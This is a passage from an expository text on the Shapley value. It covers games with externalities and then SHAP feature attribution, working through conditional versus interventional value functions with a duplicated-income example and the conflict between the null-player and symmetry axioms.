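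Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, derive the same value differently. They imagine players entering a restaurant one at a time. Each newcomer is as likely to take an empty table as to join any given person already seated. Two outsiders therefore end up together half the time. Casajus and colleagues construct a class of values from random groupings and prove that only this one satisfies the null-player axiom. Oddly, under this construction, removing one player can turn another from null to non-null, although the value still gives that player 0.

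De Clippel and Serrano object that this value can almost ignore a big difference between players. Suppose there are 101 players, and player 1 can earn 1 alone if all the others stay apart. All 101 together also earn 1, and no other coalition earns anything. The other 100 players, seated at random, are extremely unlikely to all sit separately, so player 1 gets barely more than an equal share of 1/101. If outsiders always stay apart, player 1 gets 2/101.

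For the buskers, the case for paying player 3 rests on a weak threat. Player 3 can hurt player 1 only with player 2's help, and player 2 would earn nothing with player 3 but at least $3 with player 1 under any value within de Clippel and Serrano's limits. A payment to player 3 would be easier to defend if player 3 could drown out player 1 without player 2's help. But then player 1's solo worth would depend on whether player 3 performs at all, which a partition function doesn't record.

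Neither answer measures player 3's impact well. The $0 figure leaves out that player 3's choice of partner can cost player 1 everything. From the $0.50 figure, a reader might conclude that player 3 brings in money, when the most player 3 can do for the others is avoid harming them. The square's manager would learn more from two separate figures, 0 for what player 3 adds and −6 for player 3's possible effect on player 1.

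Externalities also make it harder to say which players are symmetric. Suppose there are four players, and player 1 earns $1 alone only if players 3 and 4 are together and player 2 is alone. All four together also earn $1, and every other coalition earns nothing. If players 2 and 3 swapped places, player 1 would lose the dollar, so anonymity does not require equal pay for them. Macho-Stadler and colleagues also describe a stronger axiom that compares two players using only the worth of coalitions containing one of them. Player 1's loss doesn't count under this axiom, so players 2, 3 and 4 are interchangeable and must receive the same amount.

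### A model that ignores one of its inputs

Machine-learning researchers use the Shapley value to explain individual predictions. The players are the model's input features, and the amount to divide is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. The worth of a set of features is how far the prediction moves from the average when only those features are known. But the model needs a number for every feature, so whoever builds the game has to decide how to fill in the missing ones.

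*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines two ways of doing this. Let f be the model, x the case to explain, and X a case drawn at random from the data. The conditional method fills in the missing features from cases that match the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(X) given that X matches x on S] − E[f(X)].

The interventional method draws the missing features from all the data, whatever the known ones are:

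v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)] − E[f(X)].

Here E stands for the average over the data. Subtracting the average prediction ensures that the empty coalition is worth 0.

Suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and returns x1. In the data, x2 is always a copy of x1. x1 might be a customer's income from the payroll and x2 the same figure copied onto a tax form, both in thousands of dollars. The average income is 40 and this customer's is 60, so the difference to divide between the two inputs is 20.

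| Known features | Worth, conditional | Worth, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 20 | 20 |
| x2 only | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley values of x1 and x2 | 10 and 10 | 20 and 0 |

The methods differ only when x2 is known and x1 is missing. Under the conditional method, x2 = 60 implies that x1 is also 60, so the features are symmetric and get 10 each. Under the interventional method, x1 is drawn from all customers and averages 40 whatever x2 is, so x2 is null and gets 0. Both calculations apply the Shapley value correctly and satisfy all its axioms.

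*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes the Shapley value as the only attribution method that satisfies the four standard axioms, but the uniqueness theorem applies only once v is fixed. The theorem singles out 10 and 10 in one game and 20 and 0 in the other, so it gives no basis for choosing between the games.

### Two principles that conflict

Under the interventional method, a feature that the model ignores is always null, because learning its value changes neither the model's output nor how we fill in the other features. The null-player axiom then implies that unused features get 0. Under the conditional method, an exact copy is always symmetric to the original, because each reveals the same information about everything else, so the symmetry axiom implies that equally informative features get equal amounts.

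No efficient method can always give unused inputs 0 and give equal credit to inputs that carry the same information, though people may want both. In the example, x2 is unused, so it would have to get 0. Since x1 carries the same information, it would also have to get 0, leaving the 20 unassigned. A better way to fill in missing inputs can't remove this conflict.

The conditional method also makes x1's share depend on how many copies of it the dataset contains. With nine copies, each of the ten features gets 2, so x1 gets a tenth of the credit even though it is still the only input the model uses. Under the interventional method, x1 gets 20 however many copies there are.

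The interventional method has the opposite weakness. If the model instead returns 3x1 − 2x2, its predictions for real customers are the same as before, because their two figures are always equal. But the interventional method now gives 60 to x1 and −40 to x2. It calculates these numbers by running the model on inputs with an income of 60 on one form and 40 on the other, which no real customer has. The conditional method still gives 10 to each.

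The calculation for this model uses the dummy axiom in its full form. In any model that multiplies each feature by a constant and adds the results, the interventional method makes every feature a dummy, because each feature's effect is the same whichever other features are known. Here x1 always adds 3 × (60 − 40) = 60 and x2 always adds −2 × (60 − 40) = −40. The axiom therefore determines all the payoffs without symmetry or additivity.

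### The dispute since 2020

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the modern dispute to several papers from around 2020. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) listed at least four "Shapley values" for explaining models, which differ in how they construct the game. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) argued that the conditional method treats association as causation, and recommended the interventional one for almost all purposes. In the example, the conditional method gives x2 half the credit even though x2 is only associated with the prediction and has no effect on it.

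Aas, Jullum and Løland took the other side for risk management, objecting that the interventional method tests a model on combinations of inputs that never occur and so gives implausibly large numbers to strongly correlated features. The 60 and −40 above are an extreme case. Frye and colleagues proposed a compromise that considers only realistic combinations. When one feature is an exact copy of the other, however, the only realistic value of x1 when x2 is 60 is also 60, so x2 is no longer null and the features share the credit equally.

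More recent work mostly treats the choice as depending on the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional method for finding errors in a model and studying how it works, and the conditional method for measuring how well features predict the model's output in the observed data. This division suits the example, because an engineer deciding which input to repair needs to know that x2 does nothing, while someone studying what a customer's tax form reveals about the prediction needs to know that the form reveals it completely.

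The distinction matters most when a model leaves out a sensitive attribute. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode and ignores religion, but in this town the postcode reveals religion perfectly. The interventional method gives religion 0, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use it, but a regulator would be wrong to conclude that the lender's scores are unrelated to religion. The conditional method would give religion half the credit, which could mislead a regulator into thinking that the model uses it.

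*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) accepts that the interventional method isolates a model's response to particular features, but warns that it can mislead when features are highly correlated. It also tests a variant that draws each missing feature separately. This variant ignores even the correlations among the missing features, so it produces more impossible cases. Analysts in the study nevertheless rated it the clearest, which favours it for communication but doesn't show that its explanations describe realistic customers.

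Technical papers often choose one method with little discussion. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), for example, uses the interventional method and notes that its results also hold for several others. This is reasonable for a paper about computing SHAP values, but a reader who wants to interpret them still has to check which game they came from.

### What a zero means

*Null importance* (2026) points out that what it means for a feature to be null depends entirely on how v is defined. It also covers causal Shapley values, which fill in missing features according to what would happen if somebody changed the known ones in the real world. If the tax form (x2) is copied from the payroll (x1), changing x2 does not change x1, so x2 is null and the values are 20 for x1 and 0 for x2. If the payroll is copied from the tax form instead, changing x2 also changes x1, so the features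 are symmetric and get 10 each. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so whoever builds this game has to know which feature was copied from the other.

*Null importance* also points out that although the null-player axiom gives every null feature a value of 0, a feature with a value of 0 need not be null. Suppose a model returns x2 × (x1 − 50), where the two features are independent, x1 is 60 with an average of 40, and x2 is 1 with an average of 0. Under either method, learning x2 first moves the prediction from 0 to −10, while learning it after x1 moves the prediction from 0 to 10. The Shapley value of x2 is the average of −10 and 10, which is 0, even though learning x2 changes the prediction in both cases. Checking whether a feature is null therefore requires looking at its separate marginal contributions, not just its Shapley value.
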